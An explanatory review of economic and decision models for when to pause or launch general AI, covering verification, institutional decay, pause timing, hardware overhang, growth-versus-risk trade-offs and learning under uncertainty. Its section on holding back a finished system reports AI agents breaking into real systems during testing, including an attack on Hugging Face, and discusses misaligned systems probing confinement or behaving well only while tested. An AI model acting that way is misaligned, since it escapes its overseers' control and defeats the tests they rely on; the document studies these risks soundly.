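Inspectors can monitor computing power more easily than ideas, because advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a project needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused, and one with a hundredth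 in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower during a pause, though AI researchers could speed it up. He concludes that international limits might hold for at least a few years but doubts that they would last for decades.

A country that stopped alone might have less time. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up with the leader. A verification system that takes two years to build would not be ready by then unless work on it began before the pause or the rival also slowed down.

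Institutions for slowing AI development could also cause harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a worldwide limit would concentrate power, especially if one country used military supremacy to enforce it or governments merged AI development into a single project. Limits that applied only to democracies could let an authoritarian state take the lead. He still thinks building these institutions is worth serious effort, but accepts that the harms could outweigh the benefits of slowing down even while a substantial risk from misaligned AI remained.

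### How time could weaken institutions

Institutions can also get worse during a delay. Altman promised evaluators employee-like access in September, but by November OpenAI was offering narrower access. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought the company appeared to be retreating from its pledge. This is only one case, and Anthropic gave METR broad access during the same period.

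The pledges followed the Hugging Face attack, and public attention may fade before legislators act. Carlsmith thinks political will could instead grow, perhaps dramatically, if AI affects more people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. Support for regulation could also rise after each incident and then fall.

More capable AI will also be more useful to armies and spies. A government could respond by classifying the leading projects, which might shut out independent evaluators and stop researchers from sharing safety methods. Diplomacy would become harder too, because rival governments could not easily show each other that they were limiting their AI development.

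Companies may gain influence over the people meant to check them. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it, and large companies can help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Governments could also abuse a risk limit by using it to punish a company that officials disliked, the AI Futures Project warns.

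The two-year example can include this danger. Suppose waiting has a 50 percent chance of producing the verification system, which would cut launch risk from 10 to 8 percent. But institutions might instead decay, raising launch risk to 12 percent. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of decay is below about 41 percent.

No study appears to have estimated how much a year of institution-building lowers launch risk, or how often delay makes institutions worse. Changes in the present arrangements could provide evidence. Institutions would be getting stronger if evaluators gained wider access each time they returned, published findings that embarrassed their hosts, and caused a company to postpone a launch. Shorter visits, more deletions from reports and repeated postponement of legal deadlines would suggest they were getting weaker. An early test will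 come in 2027, when Apollo's four months end and OpenAI must decide whether to invite Apollo's evaluators back, and on what terms.

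## Whether to wait before or after general AI is built

Binder's formula treats every year of waiting alike, but a year of waiting may improve the safety of general AI much more at one stage than at another. If rivals or voters will tolerate only a limited delay, its timing may matter as much as its length.

### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom's advice to finish quickly and then pause comes from a two-phase model. Phase 1 lasts until general AI is technically ready to deploy, and phase 2 is the deliberate pause before large-scale use. He expects moderate safety progress in phase 1, when researchers do not yet know the design of the final system.

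Phase 2 begins with what he calls a "safety windfall". Researchers run the real system in confinement and look for ways it fails while slowly raising its capabilities. Progress then slows as they run out of easy improvements.

He illustrates the idea by giving each stage of the pause a length and a rate of progress. The table shows one of his schedules, and the last column applies it to a system with a 50 percent launch risk at the start of phase 2.

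| Stage of the pause | Length | Fall in launch risk per year | Launch risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 17% after ten more years |

The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, while the next five years remove only about 6 percentage points.

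Bostrom then calculates the best pause for people alive today. He discounts later years, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives less weight to each additional year of a long life. The next table shows his results when launch risk falls by 5 percent a year during phase 1.

| General AI is ready | Best pause if launch risk is 20% today | If it is 50% today | If it is 80% today |
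|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The best pause is shorter when general AI arrives later, because research in phase 1 has already removed some of the risk. Many of the calculated pauses last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The length of the best pause therefore depends heavily on how long the windfall lasts, which nobody has measured.

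In many of these scenarios, people alive today would also benefit from a shorter phase 1. If general AI would normally be ready in ten years and launch risk is 50 percent today, Bostrom's best plan is to finish it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People would get the benefits sooner, and fewer would die before the launch. But launch risk would be 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if phase 1 ran its full ten years before the same pause. When launch risk is very high, he recommends less hurry or none. If it is 80 percent today and general AI is five years away, the best plan is to let phase 1 run its full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

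The case for hurrying depends on counting the deaths of people now alive. If only humanity's survival counts and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, finishing general AI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years gives a 74 percent chance of success, while taking the full ten years first gives 83 percent. The case for a short pause also depends on this person-affecting view. With general AI ready now and a launch risk of 50 percent, the best pause for humanity on the same schedule is about 78 years. On either view, the first year or so of the pause is unusually valuable.

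The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is while people wait. Bostrom worries that systems just short of general AI could spread biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or help to start a major war. If death rates doubled when general AI became ready, the longest pause in the table would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. If death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, that pause would grow to 18 years. He thinks a sudden change when general AI becomes ready is more likely to be for the worse.

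### Danger during development

In Gan's model, AI can cause a catastrophe at any time during the 18 months of development before it outperforms the top human experts. The two sources of danger build up differently:

- State hazard, from running the current system, grows with every month that the system runs.
- Step hazard, from advancing to a stronger system, depends on how far capability rises, however quickly it does so.

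If developers slow down, they take the same steps over more months, so they face more state hazard and the same step hazard. While they pause, they face only state hazard.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later system. The hazard in a given month is:

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance) × exp(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

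Gan imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to keep the monthly hazard at or below about 5 percent for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed. This limit applies at every level because a rival could overtake at any point. The regulator has to commit to both promises before knowing how productive safety research is, and if it is unproductive, keeping both may be impossible.

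Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. In the central estimate, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total. It has at most 30 months, which includes 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the central estimate, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

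### Learn, then replay

Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", puts the delay at the beginning:

1. For 12 months, the company stops advancing capability and uses all its computing power for safety research. The existing system is fairly safe, so waiting adds little danger.
2. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much by the end of the year.
3. It then follows the same development path that it would have followed at full speed, one year late. Capability research would originally have taken half of its computing power, but now takes only an eighth.
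4. It spends the other seven-eighths on safety research until development ends in month 30.

This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the central estimate. At that minimum, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no service during the 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

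Better evidence about research productivity would reduce the loss of services needed for safety. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was no lower than the central estimate, the version of the policy that gives up the least service would need only 7.5 months of learning. The company would then use 21 percent of its computing power for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. The value of services over five years would fall by 4.1 percent, although customers would lose about half the value in the first two years. The risk would again be 8 percent. At the same productivity, the version that gives up more service would reduce it to 2 percent.

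The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. Gan notes that other forecasts of AI catastrophe are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

Even the central estimate of research productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a limit on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that limit as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve the reduction, a month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard while using only 5 percent of the company's computing power.

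That is about 64 percent a year, far above the 10 percent in the main example. At the 10 percent rate, the company would need nearly 15 years to meet the ceiling, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. The loss of services in the scenario is therefore modest only if safety research is very productive.

### When later research is worth more

Gan also works out that postponing a pause is better if the extra protection a later pause gives to later systems exceeds the protection lost for earlier systems plus any added danger from pausing with a stronger system running. Postponing becomes more attractive if research grows more productive as AI improves, or if lessons from weak systems do not apply to strong ones.

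The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
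| Three times as high | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Pausing immediately is never more than about 3 percentage points worse than pausing at the best time. Pausing too late can be much worse, because research cannot undo a catastrophe that has happened. The regulator may also have broken its promise before a late pause begins, because the hazard at full speed passes the ceiling in month 13.

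Bostrom favours later research partly because he assumes a much larger jump in research productivity than Gan does. In Bostrom's schedule, research removes risk about 23 times as fast at the start of the pause as in phase 1, while Gan tests only a threefold increase.

The two models also differ in when the danger comes. In Bostrom's model, AI causes no catastrophe until the launch, so postponing safety research exposes nobody to danger in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, the danger comes during development and ends once AI surpasses the top experts. Bostrom's pause would begin at roughly that point, too late to help.

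The truth may lie between these extremes. Research done before general AI is finished can reduce all the danger, but research done afterward can reduce only the danger still to come. If half the danger comes before that point, the later research must be more than twice as productive to be the better choice, ignoring any danger from the pause itself.

Bostrom's figures easily pass that test. The first 0.3 years of his pause remove 30 percent of launch risk, compared with 1.5 percent for the same time in phase 1. At that 20 to 1 ratio, late research is better unless more than 95 percent of the danger comes before general AI is finished. Someone who expects a much smaller windfall should put more of the delay earlier.

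### Can developers safely hold back a finished system?

A pause after general AI is built works only if developers can keep the system under control. Near the end of full-speed development in Gan's scenario, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month. A system that stayed that dangerous for a month would have a 45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures apply to a system in use. One confined to a laboratory should be safer, but nobody knows by how much.

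Binder's rule gives a rough estimate of how secure the confinement must be. If launch risk is 50 percent when general AI is finished, and research follows the schedule in the first table, waiting is initially worthwhile even if the confined system poses a hazard of 10 percent a month. The highest acceptable hazard falls to 1.3 percent a month after the very fast stage, and to 0.15 percent a month after 1.3 years. Imperfect confinement might therefore be good enough for a few months of intense study but much too dangerous for a pause of several years.

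In 2026, AI systems from several laboratories broke into real computer systems during testing or training. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face. Developers had not launched general AI in any of these cases, and the breaches occurred during the kind of work they would do in Bostrom's pause. This is strong evidence that a system can do harm before its launch.

The breaches did tiny damage compared with an existential catastrophe, so they do not show how likely a confined system is to cause one. Developers may also guard general AI more carefully than these systems. But general AI would be better at finding weaknesses in its confinement, and a badly misaligned system would have more reason to look for them. The systems that most need further safety work may therefore be the most dangerous to keep running during that work.

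Switching the system off would remove most of this danger, but researchers would lose much of the windfall, which comes from testing the system and using its help. They could run it for short periods with few connections to the outside world, but progress would be slower. Even if the system were switched off, thieves could still steal it and run their own copy.

Some plans would not confine the system at all. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a scenario in which countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top experts and does so much of the work that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but state hazard would continue throughout it. If all those systems together posed a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a month, a ten-year pause would carry an 11 percent risk of catastrophe. An indefinite pause would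 therefore be safe only if that hazard kept falling.

### Overhang

A pause before general AI is built avoids the problem of confining it, but could make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training stronger systems while chips and algorithms continue to improve, unused capacity builds up, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. Bostrom warns that this overhang could make AI advance explosively, giving the world no chance to adapt to intermediate systems.

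A second danger is that cheap hardware spreads to small projects. McAleese expects more competitors to make a race worse, and inspectors are less likely to notice small projects than large ones. This danger also applies to a pause after general AI is built, because each year more groups could afford to build their own.

The growth of computing power gives some reason to take overhang seriously. Gan cites research showing that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that continued, developers would have four times as much training power by the end of a one-year pause. If better algorithms also kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the combined gain would be about elevenfold. But both trends might slow during a pause, since investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres and researchers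 would have fewer new systems to learn from.

Even if an overhang builds up, it may not increase the danger. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of development in which nobody learns anything about safety. The company resumes with more computing power, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to their state hazard. The total risk falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. If the pause begins after about month 12.8, the danger of waiting outweighs this benefit and the total risk rises.

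This result assumes that a rapid series of steps is no more dangerous than a slow one. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could add risk if each step is more dangerous when taken quickly. That seems plausible, because people would have less time to notice a problem in one system before building the next. These arguments come from reasoning and models, and there is no record of a long pause in AI development to test them against.

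An overhang would have to be quite harmful to make a long pause worse than none. In the main example, ten years of research cut launch risk from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. The overhang would have to raise that risk back above 9.1 percent for launching today to be the better choice. An overhang could more easily cancel the benefit of a pause in which researchers learned little.

Governments could also limit hardware. McAleese suggests slowing chip progress, but expects manufacturers to resist because they have strong reasons to improve their products. He thinks a more practical option would be for companies that rent out computing power to refuse large amounts to untrustworthy customers. He also considers having the leading laboratories buy so much hardware that none lies unused, but this could bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for alignment. In Plan A, countries use tradable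 limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year.

Rules about how companies use their hardware after a pause could also help. In learn-then-replay, a company could use its extra computing power to catch up, which might cause a dangerous jump, but the rules require it to follow the original pace and use the surplus for safety. This would work only if regulators enforced the slower pace after the pause ended, when companies have the most unused computing power and are most tempted to use it.

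## Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period

The timing models discussed so far vary the launch date of general AI without changing the pace of other technology. Economists have also asked whether humanity would be safer if all technology advanced faster. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, faster growth raises the danger at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

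### Risk per year and risk per unit of progress

As in Gan's model of AI development, existing technology poses a risk every year (state risk), and each new advance adds a one-off risk (transition risk). Suppose humanity will be safe after 50 more advances, the state risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, and the transition risk is 0.1 percent per advance.

| Advances per year | Years until safety | Risk from the passing years | Risk from the advances | Chance of survival |
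|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 94.6% |

Faster progress shortens the time humanity is exposed to the yearly risk from existing technology. It does not change the risk from the 50 advances themselves, because humanity makes all of them either way. Stopping permanently would avoid the risk from the advances, but the yearly risk from existing technology would then continue forever.

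Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the first effect more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total hazard is the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress lowers this total by reducing the time spent at every level. This is true even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, since humanity has to pass through them anyway. But if the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

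The result changes if hurrying makes each advance more dangerous. Suppose doubling the speed also doubles the risk of each advance. In the example, moving at two advances a year would then give an 88.2 percent chance of survival, compared with 90.5 percent at the original speed. Halving the speed would also give 88.2 percent, so the original speed is the safest. According to a passage from the paper's December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate of growth may be limited in such cases, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

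### Why wealth may buy safety

Faster progress improves long-run survival only if the dangerous period ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to end because people who already have plenty gain little from more consumption but have more to lose by dying. As a society grows richer, it should therefore give up a larger share of its consumption for safety.

In their model, new technology raises both the consumption a society can afford and the hazard it faces. The society can lower the hazard by consuming less, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. At first it spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. Once it is rich enough, safety spending grows quickly and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

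Long-run survival is possible in the model only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as consumption grows. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Survival requires γ to be above 1, because otherwise people value extra consumption so much that they never spend enough on safety to bring the total hazard under control.

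Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent today and rises for about another 25 years before safety spending brings it down. In this example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If all technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk.

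This gain is small and depends on the government choosing the best policy. The same paper gives an example in which safety measures improve over time, regardless of technological progress. In that example, faster progress means that dangerous technology arrives when safeguards are weaker, and a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain where there had been a real chance of long-run survival.

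Even if the danger comes from making advances, good policy can still favour speed, because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. A year of testing waste water for new diseases costs the same whether laboratories run one risky experiment that year or two, so running both in the same year requires less testing overall. Protective equipment offers no such saving because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from sharing, and they call the effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous.

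### How much risk a planner would accept for growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also gives safety more weight as people grow richer, but he asks how much existential risk is worth taking for growth. His paper, *The AI Dilemma*, was published in 2024, but the figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

In his first model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI system that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

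Running the AI for another year adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent risk of losing all future life. The extra year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until it reaches ten.

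| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 2, the ratio is one less than seven times consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57 percent. When γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should stop once the ratio reaches five. The ratio is already six, so the planner never uses the AI in any of the three cases.

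Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration. His second model avoids them by treating extinction as a one-off risk and calculating the highest risk at which using AI is better than never using it. In this model, AI either raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

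| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, so the benefit of a lower death rate does not shrink as people get richer.

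Giving more weight to the future can also raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. The increase comes from counting the additional people alive in every future generation. In a simpler example, a constant number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so a planner who values all lives equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

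These limits compare using AI with never using it, and Jones says he leaves out safety investment and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Suppose that in his second model γ is 2, AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate, and launch risk is 20 percent today. Launching is better than never launching, because 20 percent is below the 29 percent limit. But if waiting is allowed and research lowers launch risk by 10 percent a year, the best launch date is about 14 years away, when the risk has fallen to about 5 percent.

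### Adding a pause to Jones's model

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden (2024) added several features to Jones's first model. In his version, the economy still grows at 2 percent a year when the AI is off, and the risk builds up while the AI is running instead of arriving all at once. This ordinary growth makes AI less necessary, and in one case it cuts the optimal running time from 37 years to 15.

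Houlden then considered a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from running AI by 5 or 10 percent, for example from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. With AI producing 30 percent growth, the pause improved welfare only if the value of extra consumption diminished fairly slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger risk reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth was greater than the gain in safety. The pause raised the value of the future by at most 3.27 percent, and the losses were around 0.4 percent.

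A further calculation let the planner choose the length of the pause. If safety work lowers the yearly risk by 10 percent a year, the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent after five years and to 0.27 percent after 13. In many of the original results, the best pause length was zero. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had sometimes settled on a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some of those cases. Houlden left the original table in the post, so its zeros are not reliable evidence against pausing.

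In Jones's first model, a search that tests only short pauses could miss a useful longer one. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, the AI is too dangerous to use. A one-year pause would lower the risk to 1.8 percent, which is still too high, so the pause appears to achieve nothing. A five-year pause would lower it to 1.2 percent, and running the AI for a few years would then be worthwhile.

Houlden's extension also assumes that pausing is enough to make AI safer. Houlden says a pause is unlikely to do this without investment in safety, and leaves the best amount of investment to later work.

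### From faster growth to earlier general AI

Some readers have taken the growth models as a reason to speed up AI development. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* presents faster AI as the solution to AI risk and cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. 2PM applies the paper to progress in general and concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

That conclusion treats a temporary pause like permanent stagnation. According to the state-risk figures McAleese took from Ord, halting all new technology for 50 years would add only about a 0.15 percent risk.

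Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stated the conditions for favouring faster AI in a conference presentation. Someone who wants only to minimise total existential risk should prefer faster development if:

- AI will soon speed up technological development across the board.
- The danger depends mainly on which technologies exist, or grows at most slightly faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
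- Policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

They added that this does not settle how strictly to regulate the deployment of AI, or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

Building general AI sooner can violate the first condition, because it may speed up one technology without speeding up the work that makes it safe. In the growth models, if policy stays the same, an advance carries the same risk whenever humanity makes it, but in Binder's model, launch risk depends on how much safety research people have finished before launch.

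In the main example, launch risk is 10 percent today, and launching in ten years gives humanity a 95.4 percent chance of success. If AI development and safety research both double in speed, the launch comes after five years with the same preparation, and the chance rises to 95.8 percent. If only AI development doubles in speed, the chance drops to 93.5 percent. Researchers would have to fit almost nine years' worth of safety work into the five years to make the faster schedule at least as safe as the original.

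The third condition also looks doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments spend far too little on existential safety, even by conventional economic standards. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid. The United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of its national income to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. At the value American policymakers put on a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head.

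A government that spends more on safety as its citizens grow richer may still respond too late, because general AI could become dangerous before the growth expected from it has made anyone much richer. Rivalry between countries could also keep safety spending low in a rich world. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries may keep developing dangerous technology at any level of consumption because they fear being conquered.

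The best reply is that preparation may depend on AI progress, since more capable AI can speed up safety research. People who expect rapid growth also have more to lose, so in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model they spend more on safety before the growth arrives. If these effects are strong enough, slowing AI would slow preparation too.

But the reply supports an earlier launch only if safety work speeds up almost as much as AI development. In the example, if AI development doubles in speed, safety research must become at least 1.75 times as fast.

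## Deciding when the sizes of the risks are unknown

The timing models covered so far mostly treat launch risk as a known number and calculate the best launch date for it. But estimates of that risk range from a few percent to near certainty, and people may learn which is closer to the truth while they wait. They can therefore do better by adopting a policy than by fixing a date today. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible finding, such as launching in year seven if the evidence is good by then and continuing safety work if it isn't.

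A policy is better than a fixed date only if people can learn something before they have to choose. Suppose launch risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 40 percent, and nobody will find out which before the launch. If the rate of safety progress is known, the best date is the same as for a known risk of 21 percent, the average of the two.

### Option value

Launching general AI cannot be undone, but people who wait a year can usually still launch it afterwards. Waiting therefore has option value, the benefit of choosing later with better information.

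Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, safety progress is 10 percent a year, and launch risk today is equally likely to be 2 or 40 percent. The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Success if launch risk today is 2% | Success if it is 40% | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Fix the best date today, about 30 years away | 96.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
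| Learn the truth within seven years, then choose | 98.3% | 95.4% | 96.9% |

Under the third plan, humanity launches after seven years if the risk was low and after 37 if it was high. Most of the plan's advantage comes from the low-risk case, where humanity avoids more than 20 years of exposure to background hazards.

Waiting accounts for 17 percentage points of the improvement over launching now, and learning for less than one. This is because research brings launch risk down to about 1 percent in either case, and the background hazard is so low that waiting too long does little harm. A decision-maker who waited 30 years without ever learning the truth would lose very little.

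Learning the true launch risk matters more when waiting is dangerous. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the best fixed launch date is about eight years away and gives an 83.6 percent chance of success. Knowing the launch risk today would raise that chance to 88.2 percent, a gain of about 4.6 points, which is about as much as waiting adds.

Learning the size of the risk also matters more if research cannot lower it and humanity has a good alternative to launching. Suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 2 or 40 percent and will not change. Launching now gives a 79 percent chance of a good future, and never building general AI gives 80 percent. If five years of testing would reveal the true risk, humanity could then launch only in the low-risk case, and that knowledge alone would raise the chance to about 89 percent.

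The productivity of safety research, the main unknown in Gan's model, may also become clearer with time.

### Bostrom's testing model

Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to his two-phase model because real tests would not reveal the exact risk. When general AI is ready, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. During the pause that follows, developers run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent of its value.

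A system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the seven starting risk levels and either launches or keeps waiting.

The average risk is 50 percent when the system is ready and 40 percent by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails.

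Bostrom works backwards from the last possible decision to find the policy that would give people alive today the most valuable lives. In most of his scenarios, the average delay under this policy is short. Systems that start with low or moderate risk typically launch within a year or two, while very risky ones tend to fail tests repeatedly and launch later. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer.

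The gains in his results are small, which he attributes partly to the tests being rare and crude. If research follows the schedule tabulated earlier for his two-phase model, the first test comes after about two months, the second after seven, the third after 20, and the fourth after six years. Tests are therefore most frequent when research is most productive, which is another reason to wait at least a few months.

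The tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems. A system that started with a 99 percent risk has about a 4 percent chance of passing the first three tests, compared with 98 percent for one that started at 1 percent. But the tests barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. If a system is equally likely to have either risk at the first test, passing all three raises the chance that it has the lower risk only from 50 to 57 percent. This difference in risk could decide whether to launch. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, a system with twice the risk should be launched about seven years later, whatever the background hazard, unless the safer one is already fit to launch.

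The model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail a test. If a dangerous system behaved well only during tests, each pass would make its developers wrongly confident. Testing would then be worse than not testing if it persuaded them to launch sooner.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about whether society learns the dangers of a new technology by waiting or by using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns as time passes. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot switch back.

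Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology can cause a disaster, and that if it can, the disaster has a 10 percent chance of striking each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology can cause one has fallen to about 8 percent. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too fast. The government can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

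Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, if a disaster would do great damage. More powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and when the benefits are growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small share of their total value. (Early on, the effect can be the reverse, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.)

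These results depend on the assumption that information arrives at the same rate however few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use reveals it sooner. If people adopt AI fully in the first of the two periods he considers, they find out whether it is harmful before the second.

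Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If people can't learn from using AI, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If they can learn from a bad first period and stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 percent. (The draft's formula has a sign error and would give 61 percent.) If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at once is best only below about 15 percent. Somewhat above that, a partial rollout is better because it may reveal the harm while limiting the irreversible damage.

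Gans writes mainly about harms such as misinformation and job losses. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. People might learn very little about such harms from a long delay.

His argument for faster adoption does not extend to launching general AI. People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it and can still change course, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. But the argument does support first using weaker systems, or giving a few people closely supervised access to stronger ones, to the extent that the lessons carry over to a full launch.

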